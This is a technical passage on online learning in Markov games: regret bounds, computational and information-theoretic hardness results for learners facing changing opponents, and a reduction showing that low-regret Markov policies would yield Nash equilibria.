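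## A single learner facing changing opponents in a Markov game

A player who cannot store a weight for every policy can still store one for every action at every state and step. The player with ten states, ten steps and two actions would run 100 copies of Hedge, one for each state and step, with 200 weights in all instead of $2^{100}$. Each copy can keep its own regret low, but whether the player's regret over whole episodes is also low depends on what the opponents can change.

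If the opponents use Markov policies in episode $t$, the learner can treat them as part of the environment, as *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) does. Averaging over the opponents' actions at state $s$ and step $h$ gives an expected reward $r_{t,h}(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p_{t,h}(s'\mid s,a)$ for each of the learner's actions $a$. The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov game with a single player. When the opponents change their policies, the learner faces a different MDP.

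### Changing rewards, fixed transitions

In the easy case, the opponents' actions affect the learner's rewards but not the transitions, so $p_h$ is the same in every episode. Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's Markov policy in episode $t$, and let $V_{t,h}(s)$ be its expected reward from step $h$ onwards, starting at state $s$. Let $Q_{t,h}(s,a)$ be the expected reward from playing $a$ at that step and following $\pi_t$ afterwards:

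$$Q_{t,h}(s,a)=r_{t,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t,h+1}(s').$$

Now compare $\pi_t$ with a fixed Markov policy $\pi$. Along any path $s_1,s_2,\dots$ that $\pi$ might take, the differences $V_{t,h}(s_h)-V_{t,h+1}(s_{h+1})$ add up to $V_{t,1}(s_1)$, because nothing remains to earn after step $H$. Subtracting this sum from the rewards that $\pi$ collects leaves $r_{t,h}+V_{t,h+1}(s_{h+1})-V_{t,h}(s_h)$ at each step, and the average of this over the next state is $Q_{t,h}(s_h,a_h)-V_{t,h}(s_h)$. If $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$, then

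$$V_t(\pi)-V_t(\pi_t)=\sum_{h,s}q_h^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big[\pi_h(a\mid s)-\pi_{t,h}(a\mid s)\big]Q_{t,h}(s,a).$$

This is the performance-difference formula. It takes the state weights from the comparison policy $\pi$ and the values $Q_{t,h}$ from the learner's own policy. A learner who knows the transitions and sees the episode's rewards can compute these values by working backwards from the last step.

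Because the transitions are fixed, $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the same in every episode. Adding up the episodes therefore gives

$$\sum_t\big[V_t(\pi)-V_t(\pi_t)\big]=\sum_{h,s}q_h^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{Reg}_T(s,h),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_T(s,h)$ is the regret, against the fixed mixed action $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$, of a copy of Hedge that receives the payoff vector $Q_{t,h}(s,\cdot)$ after each episode. Hedge keeps this regret low for any sequence of payoff vectors, so it does not matter that the vectors depend on what the other copies are doing.

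With rewards between 0 and $1/H$ per step, the values at step $h$ lie between 0 and $(H-h+1)/H$, and each copy's regret is at most that range times $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$. The weights at each step add up to 1, so the player's total regret is at most

$$\frac{H+1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{T\ln n}{2}}.$$

For the player with ten steps and two actions, this bound is 324 after 10,000 episodes, lower than the 590 for Hedge with a weight for every Markov policy, and the computation is now easy.

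Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced this method, which they called MDP-E, in the 2000s. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) describes their setting as one long run without restarts, with the learner compared to stationary policies. Their regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ needs a mixing condition, which makes the effect of the starting state fade at a geometric rate. Later researchers removed the need to know the transitions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2nT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner who sees only the states and rewards on its own path, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

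### When opponents change the transitions

If the opponents' actions also affect the transitions, the performance-difference formula still holds in each episode, but the weights become $q_{t,h}^\pi(s)$. They can no longer move outside the sum over episodes. The regret against $\pi$ is now

$$\sum_{h,s}\sum_t q_{t,h}^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big[\pi_h(a\mid s)-\pi_{t,h}(a\mid s)\big]Q_{t,h}(s,a),$$

and low regret at each state does not make this sum small.

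A two-step game shows how it can fail. At step 1 the learner and the opponent each pick 1 or 2. The next state is "same" if their numbers match and "different" otherwise. At step 2 the learner picks again and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the opponent's number. The opponent plays 1 at both steps in odd-numbered episodes and 2 at both steps in even-numbered ones.

A learner who flips a fair coin in every state earns 1/2 per episode and has no regret at any single state. At the start, either number leads to an expected reward of 1/2. In "same", always picking 1 would win in odd episodes and lose in even ones, which is no better than the coin. Always picking 2 is no better either, and the same is true in "different". But the Markov policy that picks 1 at the start, 1 in "same" and 2 in "different" wins every episode, so after an even number $T$ of episodes the coin-flipping learner has regret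 $T/2$.

The winning policy reaches "same" only in odd episodes, when 1 is the right choice there. The learner reaches "same" with probability 1/2 in every episode, so its experience there favors neither number. Counting only the episodes in which it visited the state would not help. A learner who knew the winning policy's weights could multiply each payoff vector by them before giving it to Hedge, but the weights differ between policies. For example, a policy that starts with 2 reaches "same" only in even episodes. In a long game there are exponentially many sets of weights, and they depend on opponents' policies that the learner may never see. Yorulmaz and colleagues call this "a central obstruction" to extending the normal-form argument to Markov games. The problem also affects practical algorithms. V-learning computes equilibria by running a no-regret learner at every state, but Golowich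 points out that the policies it plays need not have low regret.

### The best reply to a mixture of opponents

The same obstacle appears even without learning, when a player knows the opponents' $T$ past policies and searches for the best single reply to them. In a normal-form game, the player only has to compare its $n$ running totals, which amounts to finding the best reply to the opponents' average play.

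Averaging policies step by step does not work in a Markov game, because a policy's value involves products of the opponents' probabilities at different steps. In the matching game, the opponent plays 1 twice in half of the episodes. The step-by-step average of its policies plays 1 with probability 1/2 independently at each step, so it plays 1 twice in only a quarter of the episodes. Every reply earns 1/2 against that average opponent, while the best reply to the actual sequence earns 1.

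The player's problem is to find one policy that does best on average over $T$ different MDPs, without being told which one it is in. This is called a latent MDP. The player could find the best policy for a single MDP by working backwards from the last step, but with several MDPs the best action depends on how likely each one is, which can depend on the entire history of the episode so far.

In the earlier example from Foster and colleagues, player 1's first reward reveals which of two policies player 2 is using, and remembering that reward raises player 1's expected reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

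This game has only one state, so its transitions never change, and running a copy of Hedge at each step achieves low regret against Markov policies. But its regret against history-dependent policies is still about $T/4$. The policy that remembers the first reward would become Markov if the game had two states at step 2, one for each possible first reward. The opponent's policy would then determine which state the player reaches. So when the comparison policies can remember rewards, changing rewards can cause the same difficulty as changing transitions.

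Finding the best reply is hard even when memory is useless. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved this using a known reduction from 3-SAT to latent MDPs. A simple version of such a reduction starts from a formula with $k$ variables and $m$ clauses:

1. The opponent has one Markov policy per clause and picks one of them at random before each episode.
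2. The learner sets the variables to true or false, one after another. Each variable takes two steps, so that the state can show the learner's choice before the opponent acts.
3. If the choice makes the opponent's clause true, the opponent moves play to a state called "done", where it stays. Otherwise play remains "open" and moves on to the next variable.
4. The learner earns 1 if play ends in "done".

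While play is open, the learner's only information is that its choices so far have not made the clause true, so a deterministic policy is a truth assignment. Its value is the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has value 1. Suppose that a learner has average regret below $1/(2m)$ on such a formula, where $m$ is the number of clauses. If we pick an episode at random and draw an assignment from the learner's policy, that assignment leaves less than $1/(2m)$ of the clauses unsatisfied on average. An assignment that does not satisfy the formula leaves at least $1/m$ of the clauses unsatisfied, so the drawn assignment satisfies the formula with probability above 1/2.

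Liu and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve expected regret of at most $T^{1-c}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game, for any constant $c>0$, unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This holds even if the learner knows the game, its regret is measured only against Markov policies, it knows the roughly $H$ Markov policies the opponent chooses from, and it learns after each episode which one the opponent used.

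### Opponents built from parities

An older proof of computational hardness uses the problem of learning parity with noise. The parity of a bit string on a set $J$ of positions is 0 if the string has an even number of ones in those positions and 1 otherwise. The learner sees random strings together with their parities on an unknown set $J$, but each parity is wrong with some probability $\alpha<1/2$. The task is to predict the true parities of new strings. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds a set that fits the examples. With noise, no polynomial-time algorithm was known in 2013, and the best known algorithm took time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for strings of $n$ bits, according to *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013).

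They turned this into a shortest-path problem. In each round the adversary picks a string $x$ and a label $y$, and presents a graph with two parallel tracks, $a$ and $b$. The path starts on track $a$. At position $i$, if $x_i=1$ the path can stay on its track or switch, and if $x_i=0$ it must stay. The learner's loss is $y$ if the path ends on track $a$ and $1-y$ if it ends on track $b$, so choosing the final track amounts to predicting $y$.

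For every set $J$, there is a fixed policy that switches tracks at each position in $J$ where the graph allows it. The number of switches equals the number of ones in $x$ at positions in $J$, so the policy ends on track $b$ exactly when the parity is 1, and it has loss 1 exactly when the parity differs from $y$. For example, if $x=(1,0,1,0,1)$ and $J=\{1,2,3\}$, the policy switches at positions 1 and 3, ends on track $a$, and so predicts 0. A learner with low regret against all such policies predicts almost as well as the best parity. If it ran in polynomial time and its regret were at most a polynomial in $n$ times $T^{1-\delta}$ for a constant $\delta>0$, it would learn parities with noise efficiently.

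The learner sees the graph before choosing a path, so the difficulty does not come from ignorance of the transitions. The problem is hard only when both the graphs and the costs change adversarially. If the adversary chooses only the graphs, and the costs come from a fixed distribution, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm has regret of order $N^3\sqrt T$ for graphs with $N$ nodes. Their hardness proof also filled a gap left when Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour retracted a hardness result for changing transitions because of an error.

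Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, built the parities into a two-player Markov game with two states per step and two actions per player. Play again moves along two tracks, 0 and 1. It starts on track 0 and changes tracks only when both players choose action 1. At the last step the opponent chooses a bit, and the learner earns 1 if the bit equals the track's number. In each episode the opponent draws a noisy example $(x,y)$, plays the bits of $x$ one by one, and then plays $y$.

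If the learner chooses action 1 exactly at the steps in some set, it earns 1 when the parity of $x$ on that set equals $y$. It therefore earns $1-\alpha$ on average with the correct set and exactly 1/2 with any other, because two different parities of a random string agree half the time. With 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ sets, but if $\alpha=0.1$, recording the opponent's moves for 1,000 episodes gives the learner enough information to identify the correct one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any wrong set agrees with at least 70% of the labels is below one in ten thousand, and the correct set will almost certainly agree with more. But the learner lacks a fast way to search through the sets.

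This opponent can be described as a single history-dependent policy that flips fair coins for its first moves and then plays their noisy parity. Finding an approximate best reply to one fixed, unknown history-dependent policy is therefore as hard as learning parity with noise. If the opponent is restricted to one fixed Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary MDP and can learn it efficiently. But the opponent can also draw $(x,y)$ before each episode, and then its policy in that episode is deterministic and Markov. So if learning parity with noise is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $T^{1-\delta}$ against arbitrary sequences of Markov policies, even when the opponent ignores everything the learner does.

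The hardness of learning parity with noise is a conjecture, and another widely used conjecture, the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It therefore helps that the 3-SAT argument does not depend on parities and needs only the weaker assumption that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

### Opponents who hide too much information

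Other lower bounds need no complexity assumption and apply even to learners with unlimited computing power, because the learner cannot get enough information from a polynomial number of episodes. The table gives the regret that the opponent can force, up to constant factors.

| Result | Opponent | What the learner sees besides states and rewards | Compared with | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | A new Markov policy each episode | Nothing | Best Markov policy | $\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},\,T\}$ |
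| Liu and colleagues | One fixed history-dependent policy | Opponent's actions | Best Markov policy | $\min\{T,2^H\}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Random choice among $H$ Markov policies | Opponent's actions | Best Markov policy | $\min\{T,2^H\}/H$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Random choice among $2^H$ Markov policies | Opponent's actions, and its policy after each episode | Best history-dependent policy | $\min\{T,2^H\}$ |

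Tian and colleagues use a combination lock with a secret string of bits $x_1,\dots,x_H$ that stays the same in every episode. Each step has two states, 0 and 1, one good and one bad. The opponent decides which is good by drawing a new random bit $y_h$ for each step of each episode. From the good state, the action $x_h\oplus y_h$ leads to the next good state, where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. The other action leads to the bad state, and play never returns to a good state after that. The opponent needs only four actions to do this, one for each way of assigning next states to the learner's two actions.

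Because the bits $y_h$ are random, the learner sees a sequence of fair coin flips whatever it does, and cannot tell whether it is in a good state. Its only information about the state is the final reward, which is 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the good state and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the bad one. The first state is good half the time, so a learner that follows the secret string gets reward 1 with probability $1/2$, and any other learner gets it with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$. A fixed Markov policy can follow the string by playing $x_h\oplus w$ in state $w$.

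The learner is like a gambler with $2^H$ slot machines, one of which pays slightly better. Detecting an advantage of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays per machine. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{2^H/T}$, the $T$ episodes are too few to find the best machine, and the regret is of order $\varepsilon T=\sqrt{2^HT}$. With $H=30$ steps, the regret stays linear in $T$ until $T$ is on the order of a billion. Hedge with a weight for every policy avoids this bound only because it receives the value of every policy after each episode.

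The problem remains even if the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu and colleagues show that an opponent with a fixed history-dependent policy can simulate any partially observable MDP, a decision process in which the player sees only a signal of the true state. The two players take turns. After the learner acts, the opponent draws the next signal with the right probability given the whole episode so far, and its action sets the next state to that signal. The learner therefore gets no information from the opponent's actions beyond the signals, and some partially observable MDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn. Similarly, an opponent who picks at random from $H$ Markov policies can simulate a latent MDP with $H$ hidden variants, which can also take exponentially long to learn.

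The last row of the table comes from a much simpler game. It has one state and two actions per player, and the learner earns 1 if the players' actions match at the final step. Before each episode the opponent flips a coin for each of its $H$ moves. No learner can earn more than 1/2 per episode on average, because the final move is random. But with hindsight, a history-dependent policy can look up the opponent's first $H-1$ moves, its opening, in a list of all the episodes and find the final move that followed. With 30 steps there are about 537 million possible openings. In 10,000 episodes the expected number of pairs that share an opening is 0.09, so most likely no two episodes do. The hindsight policy then wins all 10,000 episodes, while the learner wins about 5,000.

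The learner in this game could not have predicted the opponent's last move, because the first $H-1$ moves carry no information about it. The learner's regret is high because the comparison class is large enough to contain a policy that fits pure noise. The example as described requires the learner to see the opponent's actions, but a second state that records the opponent's latest move would serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues show that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible if the comparison class contains only Markov policies and the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, though their algorithm keeps a weight for every policy.

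Policy regret is a stronger benchmark that also accounts for how an opponent reacts in later episodes to the learner's earlier play. According to *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), low policy regret is impossible in general for statistical reasons, but regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible if the opponent's responses satisfy a consistency condition. The paper leaves open whether a computationally efficient algorithm can achieve low policy regret.

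### Why self-play is a different question

The opponents in these proofs play in ways that no sensible learning algorithm would. In the game of Bai and colleagues, suppose that the opponent wants to minimize the learner's reward. It sees which track play is on, so at the last step it can always choose the bit that gives the learner 0. If it instead plays noisy parities against a learner who merely guesses, the learner earns 1/2 per episode on average and the opponent has regret of at least $T/2$. If both players ran a no-regret algorithm, the opponent would have to stop playing noisy parities. The game also has an easy equilibrium in which the opponent always chooses the bit that gives the learner 0. The learner then earns 0 whatever it does, and neither player has any regret.

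The guessing game from the last row of the table is just as easy in self-play. If both players use the policy "flip a fair coin at the last step", each has zero regret, because no reply to a coin flip does better than 1/2. The learner's large regret arises only when the opponent flips its coins in advance and the regret comparison treats the outcomes as fixed policies.

Bai and colleagues gave an algorithm that controls both players and finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum Markov game in a polynomial number of episodes. The same paper describes a zero-sum game in which no efficient learner can do well against every opponent, if learning parity with noise is hard. Two cooperating learners can still solve that game efficiently. Tian and colleagues likewise note that their lower bound does not apply to self-play, because the algorithm's designer chooses both players'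 policies.

Bai and colleagues concluded from their hardness result that one cannot find Nash equilibria efficiently by pairing two no-regret algorithms, but this follows only for algorithms whose guarantees hold against arbitrary opponents. An algorithm could fail against noisy parities and still give every player low regret when all of them use it. To rule out such an algorithm, Foster and colleagues needed games in which the difficulty comes from the players' own incentives, which they built from the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium.

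## Two players with Markov policies: a reduction from Nash equilibrium

Foster and colleagues start with an arbitrary two-player normal-form game $G$ and build a Markov game in which the players play $G$ many times per episode. Suppose some efficient method can find a short list of product Markov policies for this Markov game under which both players have low regret. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that at some step of some policy on the list, the players' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of $G$, meaning that each strategy is nearly a best reply to the other. Checking a pair of strategies for this is easy, so one can find the equilibrium by trying every step of every policy. Since finding approximate Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard, no such method exists unless PPAD = P.

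### The repeated game

Let $G$ have $A$ actions per player and payoffs $u_1,u_2$ between 0 and 1. The Markov game has $A^2+1$ states: a blank state and one record state for each action pair in $G$. Its horizon $H$ is the largest even number that is at most $A$. An episode starts in the blank state and then alternates between two kinds of step.

- At odd steps play is in the blank state. The players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ of $G$, player $i$ receives $u_i(a_1,a_2)/H$, and play moves to the record state for $(a_1,a_2)$.
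- At even steps play is in a record state. The players' actions have no effect, nobody receives anything, and play returns to the blank state.

The players therefore play $G$ exactly $K=H/2$ times per episode. We call these steps the paying steps. The transitions are deterministic and the payoffs are the same every time, so any difficulty in this game does not come from complicated dynamics.

The state is always blank at paying steps, so a Markov policy's choice there depends only on the step number. The policy therefore amounts to a list of $K$ mixed strategies for $G$, fixed before the episode starts. The record states matter only for the comparison policies in the definition of regret, which may depend on history. A player with memory can read the opponent's latest action from each record state and use it at later paying steps.

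Foster and colleagues first sketch the idea with a simpler game that gives rewards at every step and whose state always records the last pair of actions. There, a Markov policy could react to the opponent's last action, so a player who deviated might face a different strategy at the next step. Returning to a blank state prevents such reactions.

Let $x_k^{(t)}$ and $y_k^{(t)}$ be the strategies of players 1 and 2 at the $k$-th rewarded step of policy $t$, and call this pair a stage profile. A list of $T$ policies contains $TK$ stage profiles, and the claim is that at least one is an approximate Nash equilibrium of $G$.

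### Matching pennies over ten steps

In one-shot matching pennies, the uniform mixture of the four pure profiles is an exact CCE, although none of the four is close to a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the players play the game at ten rewarded steps per episode, and a mediator draws one of four joint policies uniformly at random before the episode. Each policy repeats a different pure profile at all ten steps. A player who follows the mediator wins either every step or none, and so averages 0.5 per step.

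Player 1, who wins when the coins match, can do better by opting out. At the first step with a payoff, either coin wins half the time. The record state then shows player 2's coin, which player 2 will play again at the other nine steps, so player 1 copies it and wins them all. This earns $(0.5+9)/10=0.95$ a step. Player 2 can earn 0.95 in the same way by showing the opposite of player 1's coin. The mixture is therefore far from a CCE of the repeated game.

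If $K$ steps give rewards, a player who looks once and then matches gets an average of $1-1/(2K)$ per step. At $K=1$ this is 0.5, the same as following the mediator, because the game ends before the player can use what it has seen. The argument therefore does not apply to normal-form games.

Player 1's gain also depends on memory. A Markov policy for player 1 can condition only on the blank state at each rewarded step, so it wins half the time whatever it does. The four-policy mixture therefore has zero regret relative to Markov policies.

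A longer list of policies could prevent each player from predicting the opponent's next coin. For example, the list could contain 1,024 policies, one for each sequence of ten coins that player 2 could show, with player 1 showing the same coin as player 2 at the first five steps and the opposite coin at the last five. Both players win five steps in every episode. Each player shows each of the 1,024 sequences exactly once across the list, so earlier coins do not help to predict the next one, and a player who opts out still wins five steps on average. This mixture is an exact CCE, and every stage profile in it is pure and therefore far from equilibrium. However, it needs $2^K$ policies, or about $10^{301}$ for 1,000 paying steps.

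The players can also be unpredictable with just one policy if each flips a private fair coin at every step. But then they play the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies each time. The general proof extends this to any short list of policies. If a deviating player's opponent is hard to predict, the opponent's private randomness must be the reason, and if that randomness leaves neither player anything to gain by deviating, the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

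### Predicting the opponent

In general, a player who opts out knows the $T$ policies, because regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight. The player does not know which policy the mediator drew, and may be unable to identify it exactly because two policies on the list might be identical. However, the player only needs a good forecast of the opponent's next action.

Foster and colleagues obtain the forecast with an algorithm that Vovk published in 1990, the aggregating algorithm. Suppose that player 1 has opted out and has seen player 2's actions $b_1,\dots,b_{k-1}$ at the earlier paying steps. It gives policy $t$ the weight

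$$w_k(t)=\frac{\prod_{j<k}y_j^{(t)}(b_j)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\prod_{j<k}y_j^{(s)}(b_j)}$$

and forecasts player 2's next action with the weighted average $\hat y_k=\sum_t w_k(t)\,y_k^{(t)}$. All weights are $1/T$ at the start. After each step, every policy's weight changes in proportion to the probability that the policy gave to the action player 2 took. This is Bayes' rule, and it is also Hedge with a learning rate of 1, if the payoff of a policy is the logarithm of that probability.

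For example, suppose player 2 has two possible policies, which show heads at every step with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The forecaster starts with equal weights on the two policies, so it first forecasts heads with probability 0.5. If player 2 shows heads, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the next forecast is 0.82. After a second heads, the weights are 0.988 and 0.012 and the forecast is 0.89. An early tails under the first policy would make the forecasts worse for a few steps, so the guarantee below is about averages.

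The log loss of a forecast is $\ln(1/\hat y_k(b_k))$, which is small if the forecast gave a high probability to the action that occurred. The total log loss of the aggregating algorithm exceeds that of any single policy on the list by at most $\ln T$. The proof is shorter than the one for Hedge. Let $W_k=\sum_t\prod_{j\le k}y_j^{(t)}(b_j)$, so that $W_0=T$. The definition of the weights gives $\hat y_k(b_k)=W_k/W_{k-1}$, and the product of these ratios over all $K$ steps is $W_K/T$. Since $W_K$ is at least as large as any one of its terms,

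$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1}{\hat y_k(b_k)}\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1}{y_k^{(t)}(b_k)}+\ln T\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

The excess here does not grow with the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks like $1/K$. Hedge's regret bound, by contrast, grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

Suppose now that the mediator drew policy $t$, so player 2's action at each paying step really does come from $y_k^{(t)}$. The expected excess loss at step $k$ is then

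$$\sum_b y_k^{(t)}(b)\,\ln\frac{y_k^{(t)}(b)}{\hat y_k(b)},$$

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the forecast. It is never negative, and by the bound above its expected total over the episode is at most $\ln T$. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a more tangible distance. Let $d_k$ be the total-variation distance between $\hat y_k$ and $y_k^{(t)}$, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Then $d_k^2$ is at most half the KL divergence.

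With a million policies, $\ln T$ is 13.8. Over 1,000 steps that give payoffs, the average KL divergence is at most $13.8/1{,}000=0.0138$, and the average total-variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.0138/2}$, or about 0.08. Over 100,000 such steps, the average distance is at most 0.008. Identifying which of the million policies the mediator drew takes only about 20 bits, and the forecaster cannot keep making large prediction errors for long before it has gathered that much information.

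### Why some stage profile must be near equilibrium

Suppose the uniform mixture of the $T$ policies is an $\varepsilon$-CCE of the repeated game. For $i \in \{1,2\}$, let $\Delta_{i,k}^{(t)}$ be the most that player $i$ could gain in $G$ by changing only its own strategy in the $k$-th stage profile of policy $t$.

1. Player 1 opts out, and at each paying step plays the action that is best against the forecast $\hat y_k$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so replacing $\hat y_k$ by the true strategy $y_k^{(t)}$ changes the expected payoff of any action by at most $d_k$. The chosen action therefore earns at least as much as the best reply to $y_k^{(t)}$, minus $2d_k$.
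2. Following the mediator would have earned $\Delta_{1,k}^{(t)}$ less than the best reply, so opting out gains at least $\Delta_{1,k}^{(t)}-2d_k$ at this step. Player 2's strategies at later paying steps stay the same whatever player 1 does, because they come from a Markov policy in the blank state.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of the $d_k$ over an episode is at most $\sqrt{K\ln T/2}=\tfrac12\sqrt{H\ln T}$. Each step's payoff carries a factor of $1/H$, so the forecast errors reduce player 1's gain by at most $\tfrac2H\cdot\tfrac12\sqrt{H\ln T}=\sqrt{\ln T/H}$ over the whole episode.
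4. The same argument applies to player 2. Now suppose that no stage profile is a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium of $G$. At every stage profile at least one player could then gain more than $\delta$, so $\Delta_{1,k}^{(t)}+\Delta_{2,k}^{(t)}>\delta$. There are $H/2$ paying steps, and the two players' gains from opting out add up to more than
$$\frac{\delta}{2}-2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{H}}.$$
5. In an $\varepsilon$-CCE neither player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by opting out, so the sum is at most $2\varepsilon$. This is a contradiction if $\delta$ is at least $4\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\ln T/H}$.

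Some stage profile is therefore a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium of $G$ with

$$\delta=4\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{H}}.$$

With a million policies, a million steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this $\delta$ is 0.055. With only 1,000 steps, the second term alone is 0.47, so the conclusion is weak. At $H=2$, with one step that gives a reward, the second term exceeds 1 when there are two or more policies. The guarantee is then trivial, because any pair of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium. This is expected, since Hedge easily finds sparse CCEs of one-shot games.

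The forecasting player appears only in the proof. To find the equilibrium, we run the hypothetical method to get its $T$ policies, then test each of the $TH/2$ stage profiles against each player's $A$ possible deviations. With a million policies and 1,000 steps, this takes 500 million tests, each using on the order of $A^2$ operations.

Running a separate copy of Hedge at every state and step keeps regret low when transitions are fixed, and the theorem also explains why this can fail when both players do it. In the repeated game, an action at a payoff step affects only the payoff at that step. If all the copies use the same learning rate, those at different payoff steps make identical updates, so in episode $t$ the players repeat the strategies of round $t$ of an ordinary Hedge run on $G$. Their average play over the episodes approaches a CCE of $G$, and neither player would have done much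 better with a fixed Markov policy. But a player with memory could use the first steps of each episode to estimate $t$ roughly, and then best-respond. Unless some round of the run is close to a Nash equilibrium of $G$, at least one player has linear regret once $H$ is large compared with $\ln T$.

### How many policies the argument covers

The second term of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ when $\ln T\le\varepsilon^2H/16$, and the stage profile is then a $5\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Foster and colleagues state this condition in terms of the size $n$ of the Markov game, which they define as the largest of the number of states, the number of actions per player, the horizon, and the number of bits in any reward or transition probability. The game has $A^2+1$ states, and they keep it within size $n$ by taking $A=\lfloor\sqrt n/2\rfloor$. The horizon is then about $\sqrt n/2$, and substituting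 this for $H$ gives

$$T<\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt n}{32}\right),$$

the condition in Theorem 3.2. If an algorithm finds such a list in time $U$ for every two-player Markov game of size at most $n$, the search finds the approximate equilibrium of $G$ in time $(nTU)^{C_0}$ for some constant $C_0$.

Two constants in the theorem are slightly better than its proof supports. The theorem states a $4\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, but the last line of the proof compares the sum of the two players' gains with a limit that applies to each player separately. Correcting this gives $5\varepsilon$, with the sharp constant in Pinsker's inequality. The theorem also covers games $G$ with $\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor$ actions, but the proof builds the Markov game for half as many. Neither error affects what follows, because computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard at every accuracy that shrinks like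 a power of the number of actions.

The limit on $T$ is not a serious restriction, because a polynomial-time algorithm can write down only polynomially many policies and the theorem covers exponentially many. Some limit is unavoidable, because with a long enough list of policies the players can draw a fresh pair of strategies from a one-shot CCE at every step with a payoff. In ten-step matching pennies, 1,024 policies were enough to avoid equilibrium at every step.

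### Consequences for efficient algorithms

Corollary 3.3 combines the theorem with the hardness of Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, for some constant $C>4$, a polynomial-time algorithm takes any two-player Markov game of size $n$ and outputs $n^C$ product Markov policies under which each player's average regret is at most $n^{-1/C}$. Then PPAD = P.

The condition $C>4$ comes from the limit on $T$. Here $\ln T = C\ln n$ and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n/32 = n^{1/2-2/C}/32$, which is a growing power of $n$ only if $C>4$. A smaller $C$ makes the algorithm's task harder. For example, an algorithm that succeeded with $C=3$ would also succeed with $C=5$, because repeating its list $n^2$ times leaves the average regret unchanged and $n^{-1/3}$ is smaller than $n^{-1/5}$.

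The hardness result also applies to regret bounds of the usual form, $n^aT^{1-c}$ for some constants $a$ and $c>0$. If every player's regret satisfied such a bound, the average regret would fall to $1/n$ after $n^{(a+1)/c}$ episodes, which is polynomial in $n$. So, unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time algorithm that plays Markov policies guarantees such a bound in every two-player Markov game, even when both players run it. In normal-form games, Hedge guarantees one for any number of players.

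The constants are poor. For $C=8$, the condition on $T$ first holds when $n$ is about $8\times10^{15}$. Much of this is due to the choice of horizon, and the proof doesn't require $H$ to depend on the number of actions. If the players repeat $G$ over $n$ steps instead of about $\sqrt n/2$, the game still has size $n$, and the condition holds once $n$ reaches about 13,000.

Corollary 3.4 covers constant accuracy. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, there is a constant $\varepsilon_0>0$ such that no algorithm running in time $n^{o(\log n)}$ can find $n^{o(\log n)}$ product Markov policies that form an $\varepsilon_0$-CCE. The corollary relies on Rubinstein's hardness theorem for Nash equilibrium. As Deng and colleagues quote it, that theorem excludes running times of $n^{O((\log n)^{1-\xi})}$ for every fixed $\xi>0$. A running time such as $n^{\log n/\log\log n}$ is longer than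 all of these but is still $n^{o(\log n)}$, so the corollary probably needs the slightly narrower range. Both ranges include polynomial time.

Corollary 3.3 also applies to a central controller that plans both players' strategies together, because the proof uses nothing about the algorithm except its list of policies. The corollary also covers V-learning, which runs in polynomial time and plays product Markov policies while it learns.

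The comparison may seem unfair, because the players must use Markov policies while their regret is measured against policies with memory. The corollaries do not apply when the comparison policies are also Markov, as the four-policy mixture in matching pennies illustrates. A more serious objection is that real learners could use memory themselves. Step 2 of the proof would then fail, because an opponent with memory could notice the deviation and punish it.

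### Approximate Nash equilibrium in late 2026

The corollaries are only as strong as the hardness results for Nash equilibrium they rely on. At constant accuracy, both the hardness results and the algorithms have improved.

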